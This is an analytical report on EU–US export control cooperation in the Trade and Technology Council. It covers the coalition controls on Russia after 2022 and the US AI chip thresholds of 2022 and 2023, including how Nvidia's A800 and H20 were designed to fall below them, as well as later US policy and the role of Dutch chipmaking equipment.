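# EU–US Export Control Cooperation in the Trade and Technology Council and the US AI Chip Controls

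## The export control working group and the two legal systems behind it

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum in which American cabinet members and European commissioners met about twice a year to coordinate trade and technology policy. US President Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), launched it in Brussels on 15 June 2021, and its ministers first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September. Ten working groups of officials worked between meetings on subjects from technical standards to investment screening. Working Group 7 dealt with export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain items abroad or prohibit them from sending the items at all.

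Export controls were on the agenda partly because both governments worried about new technologies with military uses that the existing rules did not cover. A more practical reason was that when only one side controls an item, a buyer it refuses can often get the item from the other. American controls can also bind European companies, which had complained about this for years. Officials from the two sides already met in an EU–US Export Control Dialogue, and the TTC gave them more prominence and ministers to report to.

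### How a dual-use control works

The controls cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. In *A Tale of Two Systems*, Bromley and Brockmann (2024) divide an export control system into policy objectives, a control list, a licensing procedure, a way of assessing applications, and enforcement. A company that wants to sell a precision machine tool abroad, for example, checks the tool's technical specifications against the list. If the list covers the tool, the company applies for a licence. Officials grant or refuse it after considering who the buyer is, what the buyer will probably do with the tool and whether it might end up somewhere else. Customs officers, investigators and prosecutors deal with companies that ship listed items without a licence.

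Export controls differ in principle from sanctions. An export control normally has no end date, applies to all destinations and serves a general aim such as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas sanctions target a particular country or person to change their behaviour. In practice the distinction has become less clear, and Bromley and Brockmann find US controls on advanced technology for China increasingly hard to tell apart from sanctions.

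Most entries on the American and European lists come from four multilateral regimes, which are informal groups of states that agree on common lists of items to control. They are the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology. The regimes have no power to license or punish anyone; each member state puts the agreed entries into its own law. New entries need consensus. Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group, and it reportedly vetoed new entries at Wassenaar in 2023.

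### One American system and twenty-seven European authorities

A Russian veto constrains the United States much less than the EU. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US dual-use controls. Congress gave the president permanent authority over these exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, after decades of temporary and emergency legislation, and BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS takes most of its control list from the multilateral regimes, but it can also add items on its own, as it did with some crime-control equipment and, from 2022, with advanced chips and the machines that make them.

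The EU's Dual-use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, applies directly in all 27 member states and contains a common list of controlled items, which the EU updates every year and draws exclusively from the multilateral export control regimes. But national authorities decide on each licence, and national police and prosecutors pursue violations. Member states also interpret some provisions differently and may go beyond others in their own law. Because the Commission cannot refuse a licence, an American official who wants to stop a particular shipment from Europe has to persuade a national government, such as the German or Dutch government.

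The two systems also grew out of different aims. The EU built its system in the 1990s to meet its obligations on weapons of mass destruction and to keep dual-use trade flowing inside the single market. The US government openly includes economic objectives and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" among the purposes of its controls. China's government uses this to argue that the American restrictions protect commercial superiority, while Washington maintains that they keep technology from China's military. European governments can reject China's argument and still be wary of adopting controls that serve American industrial policy as well as security.

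When a regime is blocked, EU member states can still adopt controls of their own. Under Article 9 of the Dual-use Regulation, a member state may control an item that is not on the common list, for reasons of public security (including the prevention of terrorism) or human rights. The Commission publishes these national control lists. Article 10, added in the 2021 revision, lets other member states rely on such a listing. If the Netherlands lists a machine, for example, the Belgian authorities can require a licence for the same kind of machine leaving Belgium. The requirement applies only once they inform the exporter that the item is, or may be, intended for a use that raises security or human rights concerns.

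Under Article 10 of the new regulation, one member state's listing gives the other 26 a legal basis for controls, but each decides whether to use it. If EU officials meant Article 10, they seem to have overstated its effect when they told companies in October 2021 that the regulation let member states "trigger EU-wide controls for emerging technologies". During 2023 and 2024, several states adopted national controls on items such as quantum computers, 3D-printing equipment and chipmaking equipment, which left exporters with what Bromley and Brockmann call a patchwork.

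Enforcement is just as uneven. American agencies, including the Commerce Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, pursue violators with fines, prison sentences and bans on further trade. In early 2023 the US government announced 25 additional prosecutors for sanctions and export control cases. Many EU states have little experience investigating such cases. The 2021 revision created an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism through which national officials exchange information, but national authorities still handle the cases.

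The reach of each side's law has caused the most friction across the Atlantic. American controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country. If a firm in Munich buys a listed American sensor and wants to resell it in Malaysia, it may need a licence from BIS for the re-export as well as one from the German authorities. The foreign direct product rule also applies American controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology or tools, even if they contain no American parts and have never been in the United States.

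The EU has always been sceptical of extraterritorial export controls and claims very little such reach itself. Its Dual-use Regulation applies outside the Union only to technical assistance that supports a weapons of mass destruction programme, a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or an illegally exported military item. Some European makers of military and security equipment have responded to the US rules by keeping US components in their products to a minimum. This is also bad for the United States, which loses component sales and control over the finished products.

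### What the two governments asked the group to do

Ministers set out the group's mandate in Annex II of the Pittsburgh statement, where the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021) listed six areas of cooperation:

- Consulting on new laws and regulations, including changes to control lists and to licence exceptions (standing permissions to export without an individual licence).
- Developing "convergent control approaches" for sensitive dual-use technologies, "as appropriate".
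- Exchanging information on risky exports, buyers and research projects, and on good licensing practice.
- Consulting on compliance and enforcement.
- Helping other countries build up their own export controls.
- Consulting on international cooperation, including before either side introduces controls outside the multilateral regimes, again "as appropriate".

This wording is soft, especially on controls outside the regimes, where a firm promise would have mattered most. A government adopts these controls alone, so they are the most likely to surprise an ally. The two sides only recognised the importance of prior consultation on them "where appropriate and feasible". Their stated reason was that controls should be transparent and equitable for exporters on both sides, which concerns commercial fairness more than a shared view of the threat. The main statement added that the TTC's work was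 "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either party. BIS would therefore break no commitment by issuing a unilateral rule without first consulting Brussels.

The Commission probably could not have offered much more, because member states make licensing decisions and the EU's control list followed the multilateral export control regimes. The annex therefore describes a multilateral approach as the most effective one. BIS gave up nothing by agreeing to this, since it could still act alone.

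The annex does not name China, but it expresses the two sides' shared concern about the technology acquisition strategies and "civil-military fusion policies of certain actors", a reference Bromley and Brockmann call thinly veiled. Civil-military fusion is the usual English name for Beijing's policy of putting civilian research and industry at the service of the armed forces. The policy makes it hard for licensing officers to judge whether a civilian buyer will stay the only user. Bromley and Brockmann also note that the reference later faded. By 2023 the ministers were promising an environment in which "legitimate research collaboration can flourish", which they read as a response to Chinese complaints about export controls.

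### The group's work on dual-use trade

The group began by consulting companies at an online meeting on 27 October 2021, which more than 200 people joined. The summary on the Bureau of Industry and Security's page *U.S.-EU TTC* lists contributions from Intel, the US Chamber of Commerce, BusinessEurope and both sides' semiconductor associations, among others. The contributors wanted multilateral controls. They said the reach of American law discouraged European firms from working with American partners, and in some cases from hiring Americans, because US rules restrict what US citizens may do even for a foreign employer. They also asked the licensing authorities to tell each other about refusals, so that companies on one side would not fill orders that the other side had just turned down.

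A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited written comments by 14 January 2022. In its *Request for Public Comments Regarding Areas and Priorities for U.S. and EU* (2021), BIS asked for concrete examples of where closer alignment would help security, human rights or joint innovation. It also repeated the complaint about extraterritorial reach when it summarised what companies had said so far.

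Working Group 7 first met on 26 January 2022. According to the *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), which ministers issued near Paris that May, the group had "consolidated" a work programme in January. But member states were still discussing the programme a week after the ministerial, according to the minutes of their meeting, the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2022). It had been under discussion since December, had been amended several times and was not due to be adopted until June. Some states wanted clearer priorities and remained cautious about the "ambitious timelines". Delegates also went through the draft agenda for the group's second meeting to settle whether the Commission or a member state should lead on each item. The Commission had to clear the programme with the member states' governments,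 whereas the American agencies involved, including the Commerce and State Departments, all answered to one government.

By then the group was spending much of its time on the war in Ukraine. In *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), a senior Commerce official, was invited to discuss BIS's work in the TTC and turned almost at once to the invasion. The group's May 2022 plans nevertheless went well beyond Russia. It was to study how each side licenses re-exports and look for improvements "on the basis of reciprocity". It was also to evaluate good licensing practice in key sectors, including semiconductors, before the next ministerial, expected by the end of the year. For emerging technologies, it would exchange risk assessments and explore "appropriate multilateral controls". It would also help other countries, starting in the Western Balkans.

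Only the semiconductor plan had a deadline, and it produced the fewest visible results. BIS issued its broad chip rules for China that October, before the evaluation was due, and neither the 2023 nor the 2024 ministerial statement reports any result from that evaluation. There was little more progress on emerging technologies. The *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), issued at Luleå, Sweden, in May 2023, promised only to continue discussing risk assessments "where appropriate". The ministers did say, without the qualifiers used at Pittsburgh, that the two sides would consult each other before introducing controls on sensitive items. They also reported that the EU and the US had coordinated the timing of their publication of new biotechnology controls. This was real but modest cooperation, since the Australia Group had already done the harder work of agreeing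 the controls in 2022, before the TTC became involved.

Re-exports got more attention, mostly because Europeans kept raising them. At a public meeting in July 2022, Spain presented options for easing re-exports of certain items, and companies complained about differences between the two control lists. According to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2022), officials replied that the classifications were essentially similar and that the group was working on differences in how each side interpreted and applied them. A further online event in July 2023 focused on re-exports, licence requirements and exceptions. When ministers met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the two sides were still "developing a common understanding" of each other's rules and mapping out measures to streamline trade.

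The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2024) cited one concrete example at Leuven, the United States' expansion of its licence exceptions for EU member states. The most likely candidate is a package of rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released in December 2023, though the Leuven statement names no rule and does not confirm the link. One rule, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations for Missile Technology Items* (2023), opened licence exceptions for missile-related items to additional countries. Another lifted the licence requirement for certain pathogens and toxins going to Australia Group members, which BIS estimated would save about 1,000 applications a year, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues three new rules to ease certain export licensing requirements*. The same rule ended licence requirements on crime-control items for seven countries, including Austria,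 Finland, Ireland and Sweden.

If that is the right package, it is uncertain how much credit the TTC deserves. South Korea and Switzerland, which were not part of the TTC, gained from the crime-control change on the same terms as the four EU states. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *United States to facilitate export of dual-use items to allied countries* attributes Finland's benefit to its membership of the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. BIS only proposed a change to address the old European grievance. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, it would remove a limit on one licence exception so that companies could use it for re-exports between partner countries.

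The cooperation also had two smaller results. The EU and the US supplied other countries with secure software for processing licences, and in January 2024 BIS reported progress on aligning the two sides' encryption controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *TTC Highlights Progress on Export Licensing, US Stresses Enforcement*. The working group's first task was to promote "the global convergence of controls", yet Bromley and Brockmann found in May 2024 that the US and the EU as a whole still had no dedicated coordination before meetings of the regimes, which make most of the decisions on the control lists.

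### After Leuven

Leuven was the sixth ministerial, and the last before elections on both sides. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised export restrictions on China at the press conference, asking Europeans to help stop the diversion of advanced chips, but the joint statement did not mention them. Officials planned to continue technical work until the elections and to spend the rest of 2024 consulting companies and other interested groups on the TTC's future. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy*, a generally critical review of the forum, counted the contacts built between officials among the TTC's most notable benefits, though such contacts depend on those officials staying in their jobs.

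Ministers did not meet again under Biden, and there is no public sign that the Trump administration, in office since January 2025, has convened the TTC. The two sides made commitments on technology security in their joint statement of August 2025, but as part of a tariff deal. It is unclear whether Working Group 7 still meets or whether the older Export Control Dialogue has taken back its work.

Much of the substantive work on export controls had never gone through the TTC. Bromley and Brockmann found that it took place in the G7, in a coalition of 39 states that coordinates controls on Russia, and above all in talks between Washington and individual European capitals. France opened its own dialogue with the United States on defence trade and export rules in 2022, and the Netherlands negotiated directly with Washington over chipmaking equipment. These bilateral talks suit the United States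 because it can deal with the government that issues the licence. They suit smaller member states less well, because these states have fewer officials to follow so many separate talks and take no part in some of them.

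## Controls on Russia and Belarus after February 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and new American export controls took effect the same day. The EU adopted closely matching restrictions within days. In early March BIS extended the American rules to Belarus, which might otherwise have bought technology for its own forces or passed it on to Russia.

The EU's Dual-use Regulation was of little use here because its common list follows the four multilateral regimes, three of which include Russia. The Council of the EU instead amended Regulation 833/2014, the sanctions regulation it had adopted after Russia seized Crimea. An amendment needs the agreement of all 27 member governments, but it can cover items that no regime has listed.

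### The four parts of the controls

In her March 2022 speech, Kendler described an American strategy with four parts, and partner governments matched each of them to some degree.

The first part covered items already on the regimes' lists. BIS had been reviewing most applications to export these items to Russia under a "presumption of denial" because Russia had used chemical weapons to poison its own nationals. It now adopted a "policy of denial", with a few exceptions, for example for flight safety and humanitarian needs. Kilcrease (2022) explains in *The New Russia Export Controls* that some applicants could overcome a presumption of denial, whereas applying under a policy of denial is a waste of time and money. All the partner countries adopted the same policy, although governments normally decide on licences separately. Kilcrease could find no earlier case since the Cold War of the allies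 adopting a common licensing policy.

The second part was a ban on supplying Russia's military. BIS put Russian military buyers on its Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and barred them from receiving anything, even pencils, except food and medicine. Partners matched this ban less closely. Some drew up their own lists, and others relied on financial sanctions to block the trade.

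For the third part, BIS looked for other technology that Russia's defence and aerospace industries needed. It chose 52 categories of items, including electronics, sensors, navigation equipment and aircraft parts. (A Commerce Department fact sheet that Kilcrease quotes gives the number as 58.) The items mattered because Russia could not make many of them itself. Until then, the United States had controlled them on its own, for anti-terrorism reasons, and mainly for countries such as North Korea. The EU copied the categories into an annex of its sanctions regulation and called them advanced technology, although many were fairly ordinary.

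The fourth part dealt with goods made outside the United States. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) applied the foreign direct product rule to the whole of Russia. A foreign-made item in a listed category now needed a BIS licence if two conditions held:

- The item was the direct product of specified US technology or software, or came from a plant or major piece of plant equipment that was itself such a product.
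- The seller knew that the item was going to Russia, or into equipment made in Russia or bound for it.

The rule also applied to shipments between two other countries if the seller knew that Russia was the final destination. A stricter version for military buyers also covered unlisted everyday goods. The United States had used a similar rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips, but Kilcrease notes that it had never used one against an entire country. BIS expected the country-wide rule to add about 2,000 licence applications a year and the wider list of controlled items to add 350.

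### The exemption for partner countries

On its own, the fourth part would have subjected European companies to far more of the extraterritorial US controls they had complained about in the TTC consultations. The same document therefore exempted countries that had committed to "substantially similar" controls of their own. The first 32 were the EU member states, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some of them had not yet put their controls into force, so BIS relied on their commitment to do so.

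Suppose a Russian electronics company orders basic oscilloscopes, which measure electrical signals, from a factory near Dresden that makes them on a production line built with controlled US technology. Without the exemption, the factory needs a licence from BIS even though the oscilloscopes have never been in the United States, and BIS will almost certainly refuse. The factory must also comply with EU and German law. With the exemption, the factory does not need the US licence, but the EU's own ban applies. German officials decide whether any exception to that ban applies, and German prosecutors handle violations. The Russian company does not get the oscilloscopes in either case, but with the exemption the factory has to deal with only one legal system.

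US law also covers a foreign-made product, such as the oscilloscope, if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022) explains that low-level American parts do not count towards that share when the product is shipped to Russia from an exempt country. More sensitive parts still count. The exemption does not cover oscilloscopes made in the United States, so American controls still apply when a European dealer resells one.

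European governments got their companies out of a second licensing system and gave up little in return, since they wanted to restrict trade with Russia anyway. The United States gained the help of European customs officers and prosecutors, who could do far more in Europe than American agents could. The arrangement also put some pressure on governments that hesitated, because the American rule would cover their companies until they joined.

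By 30 March, 33 countries had joined the United States. The Commerce Department later raised the number of exempt countries to 37, and the group eventually grew to 39 members, including the United States.

Kendler used import figures to show why partners mattered. The United States supplied about 5% of Russia's total imports, and the whole coalition supplied roughly half. These shares include consumer goods that the controls did not cover, so they show the coalition's importance as a supplier but are weak evidence of how much trade the controls stopped.

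She also reported that US exports to Russia of the newly licensed items had fallen by 99% by value from the same period a year earlier. This is good evidence that American companies had stopped shipping directly. But US exports to Russia were already small, and the figure covers only about five weeks. It also excludes European exports and any American goods that reached Russia through other countries.

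### Was the TTC indispensable?

At their meeting near Paris in May 2022, the ministers of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council called the foundation laid in the TTC "indispensable" to the cooperation on Russia. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Main EU and US export controls on trade with Russia* similarly credits the working group with making a quick response possible, because experts from the two sides had already been working together. Kendler gave more specific support in her speech, saying that officials had designed the exemption with the TTC's goals and the companies' comments in mind.

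"Indispensable" still overstates the working group's role. The group first met and drew up its work programme only in January 2022, about a month before the invasion. The Paris statement places the technical work on the controls "on the margins" of the group. Much of the negotiating took place in person in European capitals. Kendler and Treasury officials travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin, and her colleague Matt Borman spent the following week in Brussels settling the remaining issues.

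The controls would very likely have come about without the TTC. Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were not part of it, yet they were on the first exemption list alongside the EU states. The United States and its allies had also coordinated sanctions on Russia in 2014, seven years before the TTC existed. The TTC probably saved some time and helped American officials learn what European companies would object to. Kendler herself said that the response to Russia had "jump-started the work of the TTC", which suggests that the TTC contributed less to the controls than it gained from the war.

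The Global Export Control Coalition, which has 39 members, became the main forum for coordination. Bromley and Brockmann list its members as the 27 EU states, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EU is not a member, even though an EU regulation contains the controls that earned its member states their exemption. The Commission did belong to a smaller group with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which did much of the later work, and it also took part in G7 enforcement meetings. The United Kingdom is the only European member of the "Export Enforcement Five", which also includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The five governments have exchanged detailed information about violations since 2023.

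### Closing the routes through other countries

As direct sales fell, Russian buyers turned to intermediaries outside the coalition. A trading company in Central Asia, for example, could order European chips, supposedly for a local customer, and send them on to Russia. The European exporter would see a lawful destination on the paperwork and might never learn where the chips ended up.

The coalition's main tool against this is the common high priority list, which the United States drew up with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. The TTC had some part in preparing it. The May 2023 ministerial statement, quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *TTC on Export Controls, Investment*, listed identifying goods critical to Russia on the battlefield among the results of the TTC's work. The list began with 38 customs codes in July 2023. The four partners added seven that September, according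 to BIS's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia's Illegal Invasion*. They added five more, for computer-controlled machine tools, in February 2024.

BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) sorts its 50 codes by importance. Four codes for integrated circuits come first, because Russia's advanced precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia does not make them, and few companies elsewhere do. Radio navigation equipment and certain capacitors come next. Ball bearings, oscilloscopes and machine tools rank lower.

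The partners used six-digit customs codes because these are the same around the world and every freight forwarder knows them. Export control classifications are more precise, but a shipping clerk or a bank employee may never see one. However, the customs codes are broad. The code for processors covers chips with ordinary commercial uses as well as those found in missiles, so a match is only a reason to look more closely at the buyer.

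In September 2023 BIS (2023) announced guidance on what to look for, which it had prepared with the other members of the Export Enforcement Five. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Patterns, Products of Concern Identified for Russia Export Controls Evasion* lists three warning signs in the import history of a company outside the coalition:

- It received no exports at all before 24 February 2022.
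- It received exports before that date, but none under the high-priority codes.
- It did receive high-priority goods before that date, but the amount rose sharply afterwards.

By the Leuven meeting in April 2024, the TTC had set up a platform for governments to exchange licensing information on the Russia controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Talks Update*. Companies had asked for something similar in October 2021. The platform is one of the clearest practical results of the TTC's export control work, although it covers only Russia.

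The partners combined persuasion with threats in transit countries. They sent officials to explain the controls to companies and governments, and in February 2024 they held a joint session at an export control seminar in Tokyo. By then the United States had put more than 200 companies in third countries on the Entity List for sending goods on to Russia, according to BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024). BIS can also treat a company outside Russia as a Russian military buyer, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Third Country Companies and Governments Warned on Russia Export Controls*. The strictest version of the foreign direct product rule then applies to that company.

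The EU was slower to act against whole countries. In June 2023 it gave itself the power to restrict exports to a third country that Russia was using to get around the controls. It first used the power in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. Covington's *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (2026) reports that the ban covers two customs codes, one for metalworking machines and one for communications equipment. Both are on the common high priority list.

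### Evidence of effect and leakage

Officials made dramatic early claims of success. In her March 2022 speech, Kendler cited Ukrainian government reports that Russia's two major tank plants had stopped work for lack of foreign components. She also said that the carmaker Lada had stopped production and that Russian chip designers had lost their supplies. These claims cover the first weeks of the war, when companies were using up stocks and looking for new suppliers. They also mix the effect of the controls with the effect of foreign companies leaving Russia. For example, Kendler attributed one of the losses of chip supplies to the departure of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

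By February 2024 officials were claiming less for the controls. In its communique, BIS acknowledged that the controls had not stopped Russia but maintained that they had slowed it. BIS also said Russia was paying more and getting less advanced technology than it wanted. This is plausible, because each intermediary adds a markup and delay. But the communique gives no prices, trade data or method, so it does not show how large the effect was.

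There is better evidence that goods were reaching Russia despite the controls. BIS reports that items under the nine top-priority codes have been found in Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) discussed new reports of EU-made components in Russian weapons. It did not count the parts and added the condition "if the reports are true", but it thought the likely cause was that member states differed in their willingness and ability to enforce the controls.

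A chip recovered from a missile may have reached Russia before 2022, and investigators need a production date or serial number to tell. Trade statistics can show more recent diversion, for instance when a small economy suddenly imports several times as many processors as before, though some of the increase may come from local demand or from trade that used to pass through Russia.

The authorities clearly believe that diversion has continued. In July 2026 the EU added 51 entities to its list of buyers that may not receive dual-use and certain advanced technology items, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Foreign trade law update* (2026). Twenty-seven of them were in third countries, notably China, Turkey, Kyrgyzstan, India, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Direct American supply of the controlled goods collapsed, but Russia was still finding ways to buy some of them more than four years into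 the war.

### How far the two sides still match in 2026

The core of the 2022 arrangement is still in place. eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, the US government's online text of the rule as of July 2026, still includes the policy of denial and the partner exemption and mentions the coalition by name. The American controls have grown since 2022 and now cover every category on the US control list, as well as many industrial and luxury goods and some business software. In June 2024 alone, BIS (2024) added 522 customs codes for industrial goods.

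Some of this growth came from the United States catching up with its allies. BIS said its 2023 additions were meant to bring American controls closer to those of its main partners, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of BIS Export Controls* (2023). The EU had started by copying an American list, and within about a year the United States was also copying the EU.

The US rules have largely stayed the same since then. BIS last amended the main section of the rule on 1 November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The table of exempt countries in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024) dates from the same month, and the version of the high priority list still posted in July 2026 was from February 2024. BIS can add companies to the Entity List without changing any of these texts, so they only partly show how active it has been.

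The EU continued to add items in 2026. In April it added goods including explosives and their ingredients, specialised lubricants, laboratory glassware and heavy machinery, and in July it added jamming equipment and metal powders used in drone production. Some of these may already fall under the 522 American codes, so the number of EU sanctions packages may overstate the gap. The additions do not endanger the exemption, which requires European controls to be similar to the American ones but allows them to be stricter. The EU has been catching up with the United States on Belarus. Both of its 2026 packages brought the Belarus sanctions closer to those on Russia, whereas the United States had applied its original controls to both countries within about a week.

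The EU has also moved towards American methods. Gleiss Lutz compares the EU's listing of foreign companies to American secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country. The EU still forbids only European exporters to supply a listed company in, say, Turkey, and does not claim that the Turkish company has to obey EU law. The American foreign direct product rule, by contrast, imposes licence requirements on foreign companies.

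This approach has caused problems for Europe. Opposition from Hungary and Slovakia held up the April package for about two months. European carmakers found one of the Chinese companies the package sanctioned, the chip supplier Yangzhou Yangjie, hard to replace, and the EU introduced an exemption two months later. China responded to the July package within a day or so by banning exports of dual-use goods to 14 EU companies, including the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall.

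## The US AI chip controls of 2022 and 2023 and Europe's partial alignment

The EU and the United States matched each other's controls on Russia within days, but on China the United States acted first and left its allies to decide whether to follow. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan agreed a few months later to restrict some of the equipment, but the EU as a whole added nothing comparable to its common list until 2025.

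### What the 2022 rules controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) had four main parts:

- **AI chips.** A chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Computers containing such chips needed a licence too.
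- **Supercomputers.** Many other items needed a licence if the seller knew they were for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined this as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** BIS listed certain machines that deposit thin layers of material on silicon. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, that was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips.
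- **Support by US persons.** American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to ship or service equipment for those factories, even if the equipment itself was outside US export law.

BIS would normally refuse license applications, but it would consider them case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or partner countries.

BIS justified the controls by saying China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. It applied the controls to the whole country because of China's policy of civil-military fusion.

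BIS also applied the rules to chips made abroad, using a new version of the foreign direct product rule. These included chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, which has them manufactured in Taiwan. BIS called the chip control unilateral and said it would adopt multilateral controls instead if one of the regimes agreed on them.

### Why the rules caught the A100 and missed the A800

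The A100 was Nvidia's main chip for training AI models when BIS drew up the rules. BIS calculated the chip's score by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's specifications list 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). The A100 also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second threshold, so it needed a licence.

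The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid them by reducing a chip's data transfer rate alone. Within about a month Chinese sellers were advertising the A800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800 had the same computing power as the A100 but transferred data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second according to a distributor's specifications, which FX Empire also reported. Nvidia said buyers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. The slower rate mattered when thousands of chips worked together on one model. Nvidia made a similar change to its newer H100, as Fortune (2023) reported. The company had a strong reason to make these changes, because the controls put at risk about $400 million in expected quarterly sales.

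BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November, dropped the test of connection speed and used two other measures:

- **Total processing performance** is 2 × the number of multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × the number of bits. Each step counts as two operations, so the A100 and A800 both still score 4,992.
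- **Performance density** is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The A800 met both tests. Its total processing performance is 4,992, and dividing that by its area of about 826 square millimetres gives a density of about 6.04.

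The density test addressed a different workaround, replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have scored 2,496, well below 4,800. But each would also have had half the area, so its density would still have been 6.04 and it would still have needed a licence. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary, the test was meant to "preempt future workarounds".

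BIS created a lighter procedure for chips somewhat below these limits. A company could notify BIS before exporting them to China, and BIS had 25 days to object. This lower tier began at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay just below it.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 thresholds | Licence for China under the 2023 thresholds |
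|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | about 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales of the controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. BIS had learned that some Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. A Chinese cloud provider that wants to install A100s in Frankfurt needs a US licence, even if it buys them from a German dealer. The rule did not stop the provider from renting computing time from a European company, although BIS asked for comments on how to deal with such services.

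### US policy on chip sales in late 2026

The Trump administration has since relaxed the controls on sales to China, though not consistently. It halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS changed its policy in January 2026 to consider chips of this class case by case. The H200 scores about 15,800 under the 2023 formula, more than three times the level at which the United States had started refusing licences.

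BIS approved many chip exports to China under the new policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so the total is a poor measure of what China received. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

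By then the Chinese government was also limiting the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had a US licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. In November, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether. The United States still requires licences for advanced chips and is willing to grant many, but few chips are being shipped.

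### Why the United States needed the Netherlands

Europe had little to add to the controls on the chips themselves. No European company makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and a European-designed chip made with American tools would usually fall under US law anyway.

The Netherlands already restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment before the US controls of 2022. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China. They were on the Wassenaar list, and under American pressure the Dutch government had withheld an export licence since 2019.

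That left ASML's immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. Although this technology is older, a factory can expose the same layer of a chip several times to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. This is slow and produces more defective chips, but it lets a factory make fairly advanced processors without extreme ultraviolet light. In October 2022 most of these machines fell outside US jurisdiction because they contained too few American parts. The US-person rule led ASML to tell its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch employees could continue.

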